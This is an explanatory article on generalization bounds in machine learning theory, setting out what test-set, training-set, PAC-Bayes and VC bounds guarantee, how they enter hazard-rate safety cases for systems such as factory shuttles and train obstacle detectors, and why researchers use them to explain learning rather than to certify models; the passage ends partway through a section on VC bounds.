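# Common misreadings of generalization bounds as safety guarantees

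## What a generalization bound says

A generalization bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that uses a model's performance on a sample of data to put an upper limit on its average error on new data from the same source. The theory goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971 and by Leslie Valiant in 1984, and researchers are still producing new bounds for neural networks. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) defines a generalization bound as a high-probability upper bound on a model's true risk. Most of the words in that definition have a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech.

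This narrowness matters when someone relies on a bound for safety. The lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, start with a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car. The detector is right on its training images, and its makers want it to be right on new images too. That could mean all new images or most of them, and "most" can be defined in more than one way. A bound covers one exact version of this requirement. The slides describe bounds as "sometimes poorly understood in machine learning practice", and an easy mistake is to assume that a bound covers a different version.

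### The set-up

Suppose a factory photographs every part leaving its production line, and a classifier labels each photograph "sound" or "defective". The photograph is the input x, and the part's actual condition is the true label y. The pairs (x, y) follow an unknown probability distribution D, which determines how often each kind of photograph occurs with each condition. A loss function scores each prediction, here with 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

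The population risk R(h) of a model h is its average loss over D. For the inspection classifier, this is the probability of mislabelling a new part from the line. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss on a finite sample, here the share of sampled photographs that the classifier mislabels. Anyone who has the sample can compute R̂(h), but not R(h), because D is unknown. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk on the training sample.

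The theory also assumes that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every pair is drawn separately from the same distribution D. The parts that the classifier later inspects must come from D as well. Seldin (2025) states both assumptions at the start of his chapter on bounds in the textbook *Machine Learning* and warns that the results are not valid without them.

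### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose an engineer wrote the classifier h before anyone collected the sample. The loss on each photograph is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability R(h), and the empirical risk is the average of n such tosses. By chance, this average could be misleadingly low.

An inequality from Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, limits how likely that is. For losses between 0 and 1 and any margin ε > 0,

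P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, the fact that a non-negative random quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. We add up the n shortfalls (population risk minus loss, one for each photograph), multiply the sum by a positive number λ, take the exponential, and apply Markov's inequality to the result. Because the losses are independent, the mean of this exponential is a product of n means, each at most e^(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The resulting bound is e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

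The splitting step fails if the losses depend on one another. Seldin sets an exercise to construct coin tosses whose average always differs from the true mean by at least one half, no matter how many tosses there are. One solution is to copy a single fair toss n times.

Now call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

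The confidence parameter δ is the largest share of possible samples for which the bound may be false. With n = 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.0055, or about half a percentage point.

### A model chosen because it fits

The premise of that argument does not hold for a trained model. A training algorithm searches through many candidate models and returns one that did well on the sample, so that model's empirical risk tends to be lower than its true risk.

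Seldin gives an extreme example in which the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether each of 2n students was born on an even or an odd day. The candidate models include every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers, so after a sample of n students, some candidate fits perfectly and has an empirical risk of zero. But at least half of the students are outside the sample, and for them its predictions are no better than guesses, so its population risk is at least one quarter. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each candidate individually, but it does not apply to a candidate chosen because it fits the sample.

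The repair is to make the statement hold for all candidates at once. Let H be a finite list of models that somebody fixed before the data arrived, and let |H| be the number of models on it. Each model has its own set of bad samples, on which its empirical risk falls short of its population risk by ε or more, and by Hoeffding's inequality each of these sets has probability at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that a sample is bad for at least one model cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. This step is the union bound, and it gives at most |H| e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε yields the following: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

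R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The inequality holds for every model on the list, so it holds for whichever one training returns. This is the simplest training-set bound, which uses the same data to pick the model and to evaluate it.

Suppose a fixed code describes each of the factory's candidate classifiers in 1,000 bits. The list then has 2^1000 entries, and ln|H| = 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693. The factory trains on n = 50,000 photographs, and the resulting classifier mislabels 2% of them. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. The margin is √(696 / 100,000) ≈ 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points, so the bound on the population risk is 2% + 8.3% = 10.3%.

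Nearly all of that margin comes from the length of the list. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the logarithm of the number of predictors to having to learn which of them is best. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the same term as the amount of description needed to name one member of the class. The term grows slowly, because an extra bit of description doubles the list but adds only 0.7 to the 696 under the root.

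The candidates can also have unequal weights. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) fixes the weights before seeing the data, requires them to sum to at most 1, and replaces ln|H| with the logarithm of one over the chosen model's weight. Simple models get small margins if short descriptions are given large weights. The bound is also much tighter when the model makes no training mistakes. A model with population risk ε makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability at most e^(−εn). If the inspection classifier had made no mistakes on its 50,000 photographs, the bound would have been 1.4%.

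But the formula soon stops being useful as models get bigger. With the same 50,000 photographs and the same 2% training error, a description of about 139,000 bits (17 kilobytes) raises the bound to 100%. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning it adds nothing to what was known without data. Writing out the weights of a network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits. Bazinet and colleagues report that most bounds are vacuous for medium-to-large networks or apply only to a modified version of the model. Some methods avoid this by compressing the network first, which makes its description much shorter.

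### A model tested on fresh data

The term ln|H| disappears when the sample that judges the model had no part in producing it. Freeze the trained classifier, then collect m more photographs. As far as these are concerned the classifier is a single fixed model, whatever went on during training, and the inequality for one model applies again. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

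R(h) ≤ R̂_test(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

This is the test-set bound. If the classifier also mislabels 2% of m = 10,000 fresh photographs, then at δ = 0.05 the margin is 1.2 points and the bound is 3.2%, compared with 10.3% for the bound computed from five times as many training photographs. The calculation does not depend on the model's size or how it was trained.

Langford describes the procedure as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier without knowing the test examples, and a verifier then evaluates the bound. His example is a weather rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If the 100 days are test data and δ is 0.1, the bound puts the rule's true error between 26% and 50%. If they are training data, and the rule was given a weight of one tenth beforehand, the interval widens to between 22% and 54%. When a classifier makes no errors on m test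 examples, the upper bound on its true error is still ln(1/δ)/m, which is 0.03% for 10,000 photographs at δ = 0.05.

The drawback of a test-set bound is that the test examples cannot also be used for training. Langford points out that for some combinations of algorithm and problem, training on the held-out examples would have cut the true error from one half to zero. This is one reason people still work on training-set bounds.

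The two bounds also differ in the order of "for every model" and "for most samples". The test-set bound holds for each model on most samples, but the samples on which it fails may vary from model to model. The training-set bound makes the stronger claim that most samples work for every model on the list at once, which is why it needs the ln|H| term. Adding the margin for a fixed model to the factory's 2% training error gives 2.5%, but the proof supports only a bound of 10.3%.

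### PAC-Bayes bounds and conformal prediction

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", often appear in the same discussions. A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior distribution P over models, fixed before seeing the data, and holds for every distribution Q over models that training might then produce. It replaces ln|H| with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P, so it can handle models with real-valued weights. The bound limits the average population risk of models drawn from Q, which is the risk of a randomized predictor that draws a new model for each input.

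Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels or an interval of values. The split version fits any model on part of the data, measures its errors on a separate calibration sample, and makes the sets just large enough to contain the truth for slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of the calibration points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that with i.i.d. data, the set for the next input contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model, though a poor model produces large sets. This property is called marginal coverage, and its probability is an average over inputs and calibration samples.

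### The order of the statement

The training-set bound holds for any distribution D. For at least a share 1 − δ of the samples that D could produce, every model on the list H has an average loss over D that is at most its average loss on the sample plus the margin.

In a generalization bound, only the sample is random. The population risk R(h) of any given model h is fixed but unknown. Seldin repeats this point because the inequality is usually written with R(h) on the left, which makes R(h) look like the quantity that varies. In practice we have a single sample, and as Gerchinovitz and colleagues put it, we "bet" that it is not one for which the inequality fails.

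Each phrase in the statement specifies one quantity, which a hurried reader can mistake for a similar one.

| Phrase | Quantity in the theorem | What a reader may put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| for any distribution D | the source of the sample, whatever it is | the conditions that the model will meet in use |
| for a share 1 − δ of samples | how often the draw of a sample turns out well | the chance that this model is safe, or the share of inputs it gets right |
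| for every model on the list | models that somebody listed before seeing the data | a model or a list that somebody adjusted afterwards |
| the model h | the exact predictor in the inequality | the version that the developer ships |
| average | the mean over all inputs, common and rare | the error on one input or in one group |
| loss | the function in the proof, here 1 per mistake | another measure of error, or the harm a mistake does |
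| at most | a ceiling | a forecast |

Sceptics as well as enthusiasts misread the last row. The classifier's true error rate may well be close to 2% even though the bound is 10.3%, so the bound is not a prediction that it will fail on one part in ten. A high bound is weak evidence that a model is bad.

None of these swaps makes the theorem false. Suppose the factory's manager promises a customer that at most 10.3% of defective parts will slip through. The inequality still holds for the error rate over all parts, sound and defective together, but it does not limit the share of defective parts that get past the classifier to 10.3%. The theorem would support the promise only with a further premise connecting the two quantities. The manager may still be right, but showing that would take other evidence, such as a test on a sample made up only of defective parts.

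## The case for using bounds as safety evidence

Some engineers and researchers want to use generalization bounds as evidence in safety arguments. They point out that safety engineering already has a way to get from an error rate to a conclusion about harm. To certify an aircraft or a train, engineers estimate how often each component fails, combine those rates into the rate of a dangerous event, and compare the result with a limit. They would treat a bound on a model's error as another failure rate in this calculation.

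### Tolerable hazard rates

Safety engineers try to show that a dangerous situation will be rare enough, rather than impossible. The highest acceptable frequency, usually per hour of operation, is called the tolerable hazard rate, and it is lower when the possible outcome is worse. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the figures for US airliners. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers may have an average probability of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one in ten million. For a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, the figure is 10⁻⁹. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) has the same two rates for failures of railway equipment that could lead directly to a fatal accident. A company that demonstrates the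 relevant rate does not have to reduce the risk further.

Neither regulator relies on numbers alone. The FAA says that a design that meets its figures provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", and with narrow exceptions it rejects any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The European Commission also requires companies to control design faults through quality procedures. People who want to use bounds are asking for them to count as one kind of evidence among several, which is a more modest request than critics sometimes suppose.

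Engineers have mostly not calculated failure probabilities for ordinary software. A program in a given state always responds to the same input in the same way, so its faults are systematic, unlike the random breakdown of a worn part. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the avionics software standard DO-178C, which states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Developers instead follow stricter procedures when a failure would be more dangerous. They aim for a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4, an approach that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) still describes as the established solution for software.

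Neural networks and conventional software are both deterministic, but Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* for treating them differently. They reason that a learned model almost certainly has faults that nobody will remove, and that chance determines which inputs it encounters. Each fault therefore has some probability of being triggered, which statistical testing can estimate.

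Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a budget for the probability that a safety function fails when it is called on. The budget is 0.1 at SIL 1 and 0.0001 at SIL 4. At SIL 1, they allot 0.05 to hardware and 0.05 to the learned classifier. Of the classifier's share, 0.025 covers its rate of dangerous misclassifications and 0.025 covers the chance that the confidence limits behind that rate are wrong.

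### From an error bound to a hazard rate

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using a generalization bound in this kind of analysis. Developers would train a classifier, measure its errors in controlled experiments and compute a bound. If the bound was too high, they would add data, including rare cases and near misses, and train again. Once it was low enough, safety engineers would work out which classification errors could lead to which hazards, use the bound to calculate the probability of each hazard, and compare that with the tolerable rate. Kaindl and Kramer prefer the bound to the measured error because it is more conservative. They also consider their plan more ambitious than the automotive standard ISO 26262, which doesn't require developers to estimate the probability of a software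 failure.

A component makes an error when it gives a wrong answer, and it fails when it can no longer do its job. The computer that runs the classifier may cause a failure, so the safety calculation has to include hardware failure rates as well as the error bound.

Suppose an automated shuttle carries goods across a factory yard. The hazard is that it keeps driving while a person is in its path, and the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The shuttle uses a camera and a classifier to detect people, and a separate laser scanner stops it if anything comes close. The figures below are invented.

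| Link | Figure | What the link needs |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps into the path | 0.1 times per hour | records from comparable yards |
| The classifier misses the person | at most 10⁻⁴ per encounter | a bound on misses, for the installed model, from encounters like those in the yard |
| The classifier's computer fails unnoticed | at most 10⁻⁴ per encounter | hardware reliability data |
| The scanner then fails to stop the shuttle | at most 10⁻³ | evidence about the scanner in the encounters where the camera system has failed |
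| The shuttle drives on | at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | all of the above |

The classifier's figure is a test-set bound. The developers recorded 30,000 separate encounters not used in training, and the classifier missed nobody, so at δ = 0.05 the bound on its miss rate is ln(20)/30,000, or about 10⁻⁴. The probabilities of the two ways the camera system can fail add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by the encounter rate and the scanner's failure rate gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fifth of the limit.

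The chain is attractive because it saves so much testing. With one encounter every ten hours, the developers needed 300,000 hours of driving. To show a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly, at the same confidence, they would have needed 30 million hours without an incident. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 300 million hours of failure-free operation.

But the argument can fail at each step. A bound on the classifier's error over all images would not be enough, because most images show an empty yard. A thousand video frames of one person do not count as a thousand independent encounters. If bad weather affects both the camera and the scanner, so that the scanner fails in one out of 50 of the encounters that the camera system misses, the hazard rate rises to 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the limit. The product also does not account for the 5% of samples for which the bound may be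 false.

The case also depends on the type of bound, and is strongest with test-set bounds. If the classifier's 10⁻⁴ is replaced with a training-set bound of 10%, like the one for the inspection classifier, the hazard rate comes to 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times too high. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that practically useful bounds for deep learning were only just emerging, and that a recent one still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. They also admitted that their procedure makes "heuristic use" of learning theory, since adding hand-picked rare cases can violate the assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution.

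*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates a hazard rate for driverless freight trains from the error rates of their obstacle detector's components. The detector has three modules, each with two channels, one of which uses a neural network and the other a conventional image-processing program. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, which is in line with published error rates. If the channels err independently, both channels in a module miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and all three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³. With two obstacles or degraded views a day, the hazard rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷.

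A classifier that misses one obstacle in 25 can, on paper, be part of an acceptable system. Almost all of the improvement comes from the channels' independence. To support the claim of independence, Gleirscher and colleagues propose finding the pixels that each channel relied on and testing whether the two sets are statistically related. This seems to be weak evidence, because two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object at night. If every channel missed the same one obstacle in 10,000, the hazard rate would be at least 8 × 10⁻⁶, about 80 times the limit.

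A safety argument can still hold when one of its conditions is partly violated, if someone can quantify the effect. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign recognizer for German roads that is allowed to miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. To demonstrate this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 test images, it must miss fewer than 149. They then suppose that 0.05% of its use falls outside the intended conditions, for instance across the French border, and assume that it always fails there. This lowers the permitted miss rate on German roads to 0.15%. Allowing for mistakes in 0.1% of the test labels lowers it by another 0.1 percentage points, to 0.05%. A monitor that catches some misses during driving offsets part of this reduction.

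However, the 0.05% for out-of-scope use comes from fleet records and expert judgement, not from a theorem. Kläs and colleagues also give no credit to advanced detectors of unfamiliar input, because nobody has a representative sample of everything a car might meet outside its intended conditions.

### MLCERT and machine-checked bounds

Supporters also value bounds because other people can check them. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, took this furthest at the time with MLCERT, a system for proving generalization bounds in Coq. Coq is a proof assistant, a program in which people write out a proof in full and a small checker verifies every step. They proved the test-set bound, and also the training-set bound for a finite list of models. A script then imports a network trained with ordinary software and generates the theorem for that network. Bagnall and Stewart had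 uses like the shuttle in mind. An engineer might start from a bound on a network's error and go on to prove that a brake controller will, with high probability, apply enough force to stop a car.

The system was tested on EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, using a small network with ten hidden units, 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images. One version stored each weight in 2 bits and the other in 16. The confidence parameter δ was 10⁻⁹.

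| Weights | Description length | Training error | Test error | Training-set bound | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 bits | 7.5% | 7.4% | 22.7% | 9.0% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 bits | 4.2% | 4.3% | 47.1% | 5.9% |

The 16-bit network makes fewer mistakes but has a much worse training-set bound, because its description is eight times as long. The margin of the test-set bound is 1.6 points for both networks. Bagnall and Stewart conceded that requiring 40,000 test examples is unrealistic for some data sets. The requirement is that high largely because δ is very small. At δ = 0.05, about 5,800 examples would give the same margin.

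Bagnall and Stewart hoped to tighten the training-set figures with PAC-Bayes bounds, but progress has been slow. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the best such bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. Machine-checking has since been extended to infinite model classes, which MLCERT did not cover. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) verified bounds for these classes with the proof assistant Lean in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. Their bounds replace the length of the list of models with a measure of how well the class can fit random signs. To write out the proof, they had to state technical conditions that textbooks usually leave implicit.

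The Coq proof gives a safety assessor confidence in the derivation, including that nobody has dropped the ln|H| term or applied the margin for a fixed model to a trained one. It does not show that the data fit the theorem, because it assumes that the samples are independent. The proof would still go through if the 40,000 test images were all copies of one digit. Bagnall and Stewart acknowledge that someone may poison the training data or interfere with the sampling, and that the inputs may change after deployment. They also measured accuracy with an unverified program outside Coq. Another danger is that the proof may not match the running software. As *TorchLean* (2026) puts it, a robustness certificate for the wrong version of a network "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

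### The reply to critics

Supporters of bounds argue that every safety argument is conditional, in reply to critics who object that a bound's assumptions rarely hold outside the laboratory. The FAA's finding that a catastrophic failure will not occur in service applies only to aircraft built, flown and maintained according to approved procedures. Hardware failure rates vary with temperature, and Kaindl and Kramer expect to handle a classifier's operating conditions in the same way. A bound's conditions are at least written down, and bounds like the factory's have few conditions and none on the shape of the distribution.

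Levy and Perl (2026) make a recent version of this case in *Bounding the Black Box*. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system has to withstand. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate by sampling, without access to the model's internals. Levy and Perl call the resulting certificate "explicitly conditional" on that range. An outside body can repeat the test and potentially refute the certificate, which it cannot do with oversight logs or the appointment of a safety officer. Among regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for generalization bounds. The PROSAC method offers statistical certificates for models under attack.

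Levy and Perl's own method gives up some of the advantage because it assumes that the model's scores under disturbance follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. They report that this assumption often fails for language models given text with typing errors. The formal guarantee then no longer holds, even where the estimates remain accurate. Avoiding the assumption can require far too many tests, as in their example of an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if each test counted as a full hour of driving, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests for a margin that small at 99% confidence. With no failures at all, the sharper bound would still require 4.6 billion. At such rates, a distribution-free bound on a single component is impractical, and the safety argument has to rely on independent barriers, as in the shuttle and the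 train.

The reply does answer the charge that a conditional guarantee is worthless. It does not relieve anyone of checking the conditions, and for a particular system the case stands or falls with these questions:

- Is an average over all encounters good enough, or do the errors fall mainly on certain people or situations?
- How should the hazard calculation treat the share δ of samples for which the bound may be false?
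- Does the bound apply to the installed model or to a compressed or randomized relative, a gap that disagreement-based certificates try to close?
- Does the loss in the theorem count the error that leads to the hazard?
- Are the errors similar in the harm they do, or are a few of them far worse than the rest?
- Did the data come, independently, from the conditions that the system will meet in use?
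- Did anyone choose the model, or the bound, after looking at the data that went into it?

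## The case that bounds explain learning and do not certify models

The shuttle's safety case required a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴. Most researchers who publish generalization bounds want to explain why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data, and what makes its error larger or smaller. They are not trying to show that a model meets a limit like the shuttle's. On this view, anyone who certifies a model with such a bound is using it in a way its authors never intended.

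Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) write in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that no expert would be surprised to find a published bound vacuous once someone computes it. They report that the usual defence is that the constants could be improved, or that bounds are meant to identify qualitative patterns and inspire new algorithms.

Explaining learning and certifying a model even call for different bounds. The safety case in the previous section was strongest with a test-set bound. Dziugaite and colleagues call the same bound "essentially silent" as a theory, because it depends on every detail of one set of weights and one data source. It can't be used to predict what would happen if the network were deeper or the training set smaller. A bound based only on the architecture and the number of examples can be used this way, even for networks nobody has trained yet, although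 the predictions are usually poor for deep networks.

### Measures, bounds and tight bounds

Much of this research concerns generalization measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network, and sometimes its training data, that are supposed to rise and fall with the generalization gap. Examples are the number of weights and the distance the weights moved during training. Researchers often take a measure from a proved bound and drop the constants and smaller terms, so the resulting number is no longer a bound on the gap. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) uses "bound" and "measure" interchangeably, on the grounds that both are best read as diagnostics in modern deep networks. That does little harm among specialists, but a safety assessor needs to distinguish the two.

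| Result | What somebody has established | What it supports about one model |
|---|---|---|
| A measure that correlates with test error | in some experiment, networks with lower values tended to have smaller gaps | a guess about which of two similar networks is better |
| A proved bound | the population risk is at most the computed value, except on a share δ of samples | a ceiling, which may be above 100% |
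| A proved bound that is tight enough to use | the same, and the value is below the limit for the application | a premise in a safety argument |

A formula can also lose its guarantee if someone changes the model after training. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. One bound on its error is proportional to the size of its weight vector. Halving all the weights halves the formula's value without changing any prediction. The proof covers only weights that meet the training constraints, which the halved weights violate.

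### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the best-known test of generalization measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven training settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained a convolutional network for every combination, 3⁷ = 2,187 in all, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted which networks did better. Counting repeats and a second data set, they trained more than 10,000 networks, and they examined over 40 measures.

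Jiang and colleagues' basic score was Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalization gap. The score is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. A measure can do well on τ by tracking a single setting. One that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362. So they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this second score, Ψ, the depth-only measure drops to 0.11.

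| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm (based on products of squared weights along each route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness bound (based on the worst small change to the weights) | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
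| The true gap plus a little random noise, for comparison | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound ranked the networks largely backwards, as those with lower values tended to have larger gaps. This does not refute the theorem behind it, because an upper bound can be valid even if it is far too high for every network and highest for those with the smallest gaps. The sharpness bound is in theory always higher than the PAC-Bayes bound, and so a weaker guarantee, but it ranked the networks better. The measure that ranked them best was a single component of a bound, used without the rest.

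Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a measure still gave information about the generalization gap once up to two of the training settings were known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best measure in the table scored 0.054. In their introduction, they list guarantees for safety-critical uses among the benefits of understanding generalization. Their experiment could not provide such guarantees, because multiplying a measure by a thousand leaves all these scores unchanged.

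Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages hide failures. They compared 24 of these measures on 1.6 million pairs of training runs, looking separately at each change, such as going from two layers to three. For every measure, they found at least one change where it was always wrong about whether error would rise or fall. Some norm-based measures rose with more training data, although error generally fell. This is a concern for anyone assessing a single model, because good average performance across thousands of networks does not show that a measure works for that model.

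### Why no bound is tight everywhere

These experiments left open whether a cleverer proof could produce a tight bound. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a large family of bounds cannot be uniformly tight. A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the population risk for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution. Their results apply to overparameterized models, which can fit the training data in many ways that disagree on new data.

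The first theorem uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a model class, which is the largest number d of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible labelling. If the training set has n ≤ d/2 examples, any estimate of the population risk computed only from the training set, the trained model and the model class is off by about (d − n)/(4d) or more in a large share of cases. This error is at least one eighth when n ≤ d/2.

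The earlier example of 2n students with even or odd birthdays can illustrate the proof idea. Suppose coin tosses decide the true labels, and two programs each receive the labels of n students. The first is built to favor one complete list of labels, which happens to be the true one, and returns that list. The second copies the n labels it received and tosses a coin for each of the others. Both have an empirical risk of zero, but the first program's list has a population risk of zero, while the second's has a population risk of about a quarter or more, as before.

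An assessor who receives only the training set and the finished list cannot tell which program produced the list. In both cases, the list is correct for the sampled students and looks like coin tosses for the rest, and each combination of sample and list is equally likely under both programs. Any formula based on that information therefore gives the same results for both programs, and no single number is within one eighth of both zero and a value above a quarter.

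For safety purposes, it matters that the bound errs by being too high. A valid upper bound has to cover the guessing program, so it must also give the perfect list a value of about a quarter or more. The theorem explains why low bounds are rare for large models, but it gives no reason to doubt a valid bound that is low. Fresh data would also separate the two programs quickly, because a list that is wrong for a quarter of the students has only a 0.3% chance of being right for all of 20 students drawn at random.

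The formula could also use the training algorithm, since the two programs are clearly different, but Gastpar and colleagues' second theorem limits how much this helps. When there is too little data to learn every distribution, an algorithm that does well on some distributions must do badly on others. Suppose a distribution it does well on and one it does badly on often produce the same training set. On that set, the algorithm returns the same model and the formula gives the same number, but the model's true error is low for one distribution and high for the other. The formula must be wrong by at least half the difference between those errors for one of the distributions.

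The example uses linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11, where any two different functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. The algorithm fits the data and prefers a particular subfamily of these functions. For at least some distributions in the class, any estimate of its error is then off by about 0.45 or more with probability above 0.4. Even full knowledge of the algorithm therefore helps very little, since guessing "no error" or "90% error" by coin toss would be wrong about half the time.

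A bound can avoid both theorems if it is stated for specific distributions or under a suitable assumption about the algorithm. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed one of the first non-vacuous bounds for an overparameterized network on real data, using handwritten digits. Gastpar and colleagues argue that its tightness depends on unstated assumptions, for instance that training on such data ends near its starting point, in a region where small changes to the weights hardly matter.

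They also acknowledge the objection that uniform tightness may not matter, because in practice people can check whether a particular bound is tight. This objection seems right for certification. An assessor needs one low number for one model, and a bound that would be useless on other data can still provide it. A general theory of why networks generalize does need uniform tightness.

### The fragility audit

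Zhang and Louis instead tested how the measures respond to small changes in training. A deep network's test error usually changes little after a slight change to the learning rate or a switch to a similar optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. A measure that captures what drives the error should also change little. They kept the data and architecture fixed, changed one training setting at a time, and recorded how each measure behaved as the training set grew, as training continued past a perfect fit, and as the data became harder.

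The path norm failed badly, differing by orders of magnitude between training setups whose test error barely differed. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on pictures of clothing with the optimizer SGD, it started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the optimizer Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not move in a consistent direction. When Adam's learning rate was reduced from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude.

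Zhang and Louis also replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the task harder. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels grew, but at 0.1 it rose. A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings, but its values were nearly identical for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the photographs are much harder for the network.

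The cleanest test used networks whose predictions do not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Zhang and Louis proved that steadily increasing the learning rate, with matching adjustments, makes the weights of such a network grow without affecting its predictions at any step. When they tried this on handwritten digits, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

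To quantify fragility, they trained three architectures on two data sets with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then calculated the median difference in the logarithm of each measure across pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point.

| Measure | Median log difference | Typical factor between two equally good networks |
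|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.084 | 1.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, original form | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

Zhang and Louis point out that stability alone is not enough, since the number of weights is perfectly stable here but predicts error poorly. They also consider the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer influences which function the network learns. They accept this where the predictions change, but the predictions do not change in the test with growing weights.

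A fragile bound can still be correct, because two very different upper bounds can both be valid. But fragility undermines the argument that a drop in the bound shows the model has improved. A developer may retrain a model, find that its path norm has fallen by a factor of a thousand, and present this as evidence that the model is now more reliable, when only the optimizer changed.

### Sample sizes and learnability

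Many bounds appear in papers only as formulas or rates, and readers can mistake these for guarantees about a particular model. The standard example is the VC bound, which extends the training-set bound from a finite list to an infinite class by replacing ln|H| with a term based on the VC dimension. Leaving out constants, which vary between textbooks, the generalization gap of every model in the class is at most about

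√( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

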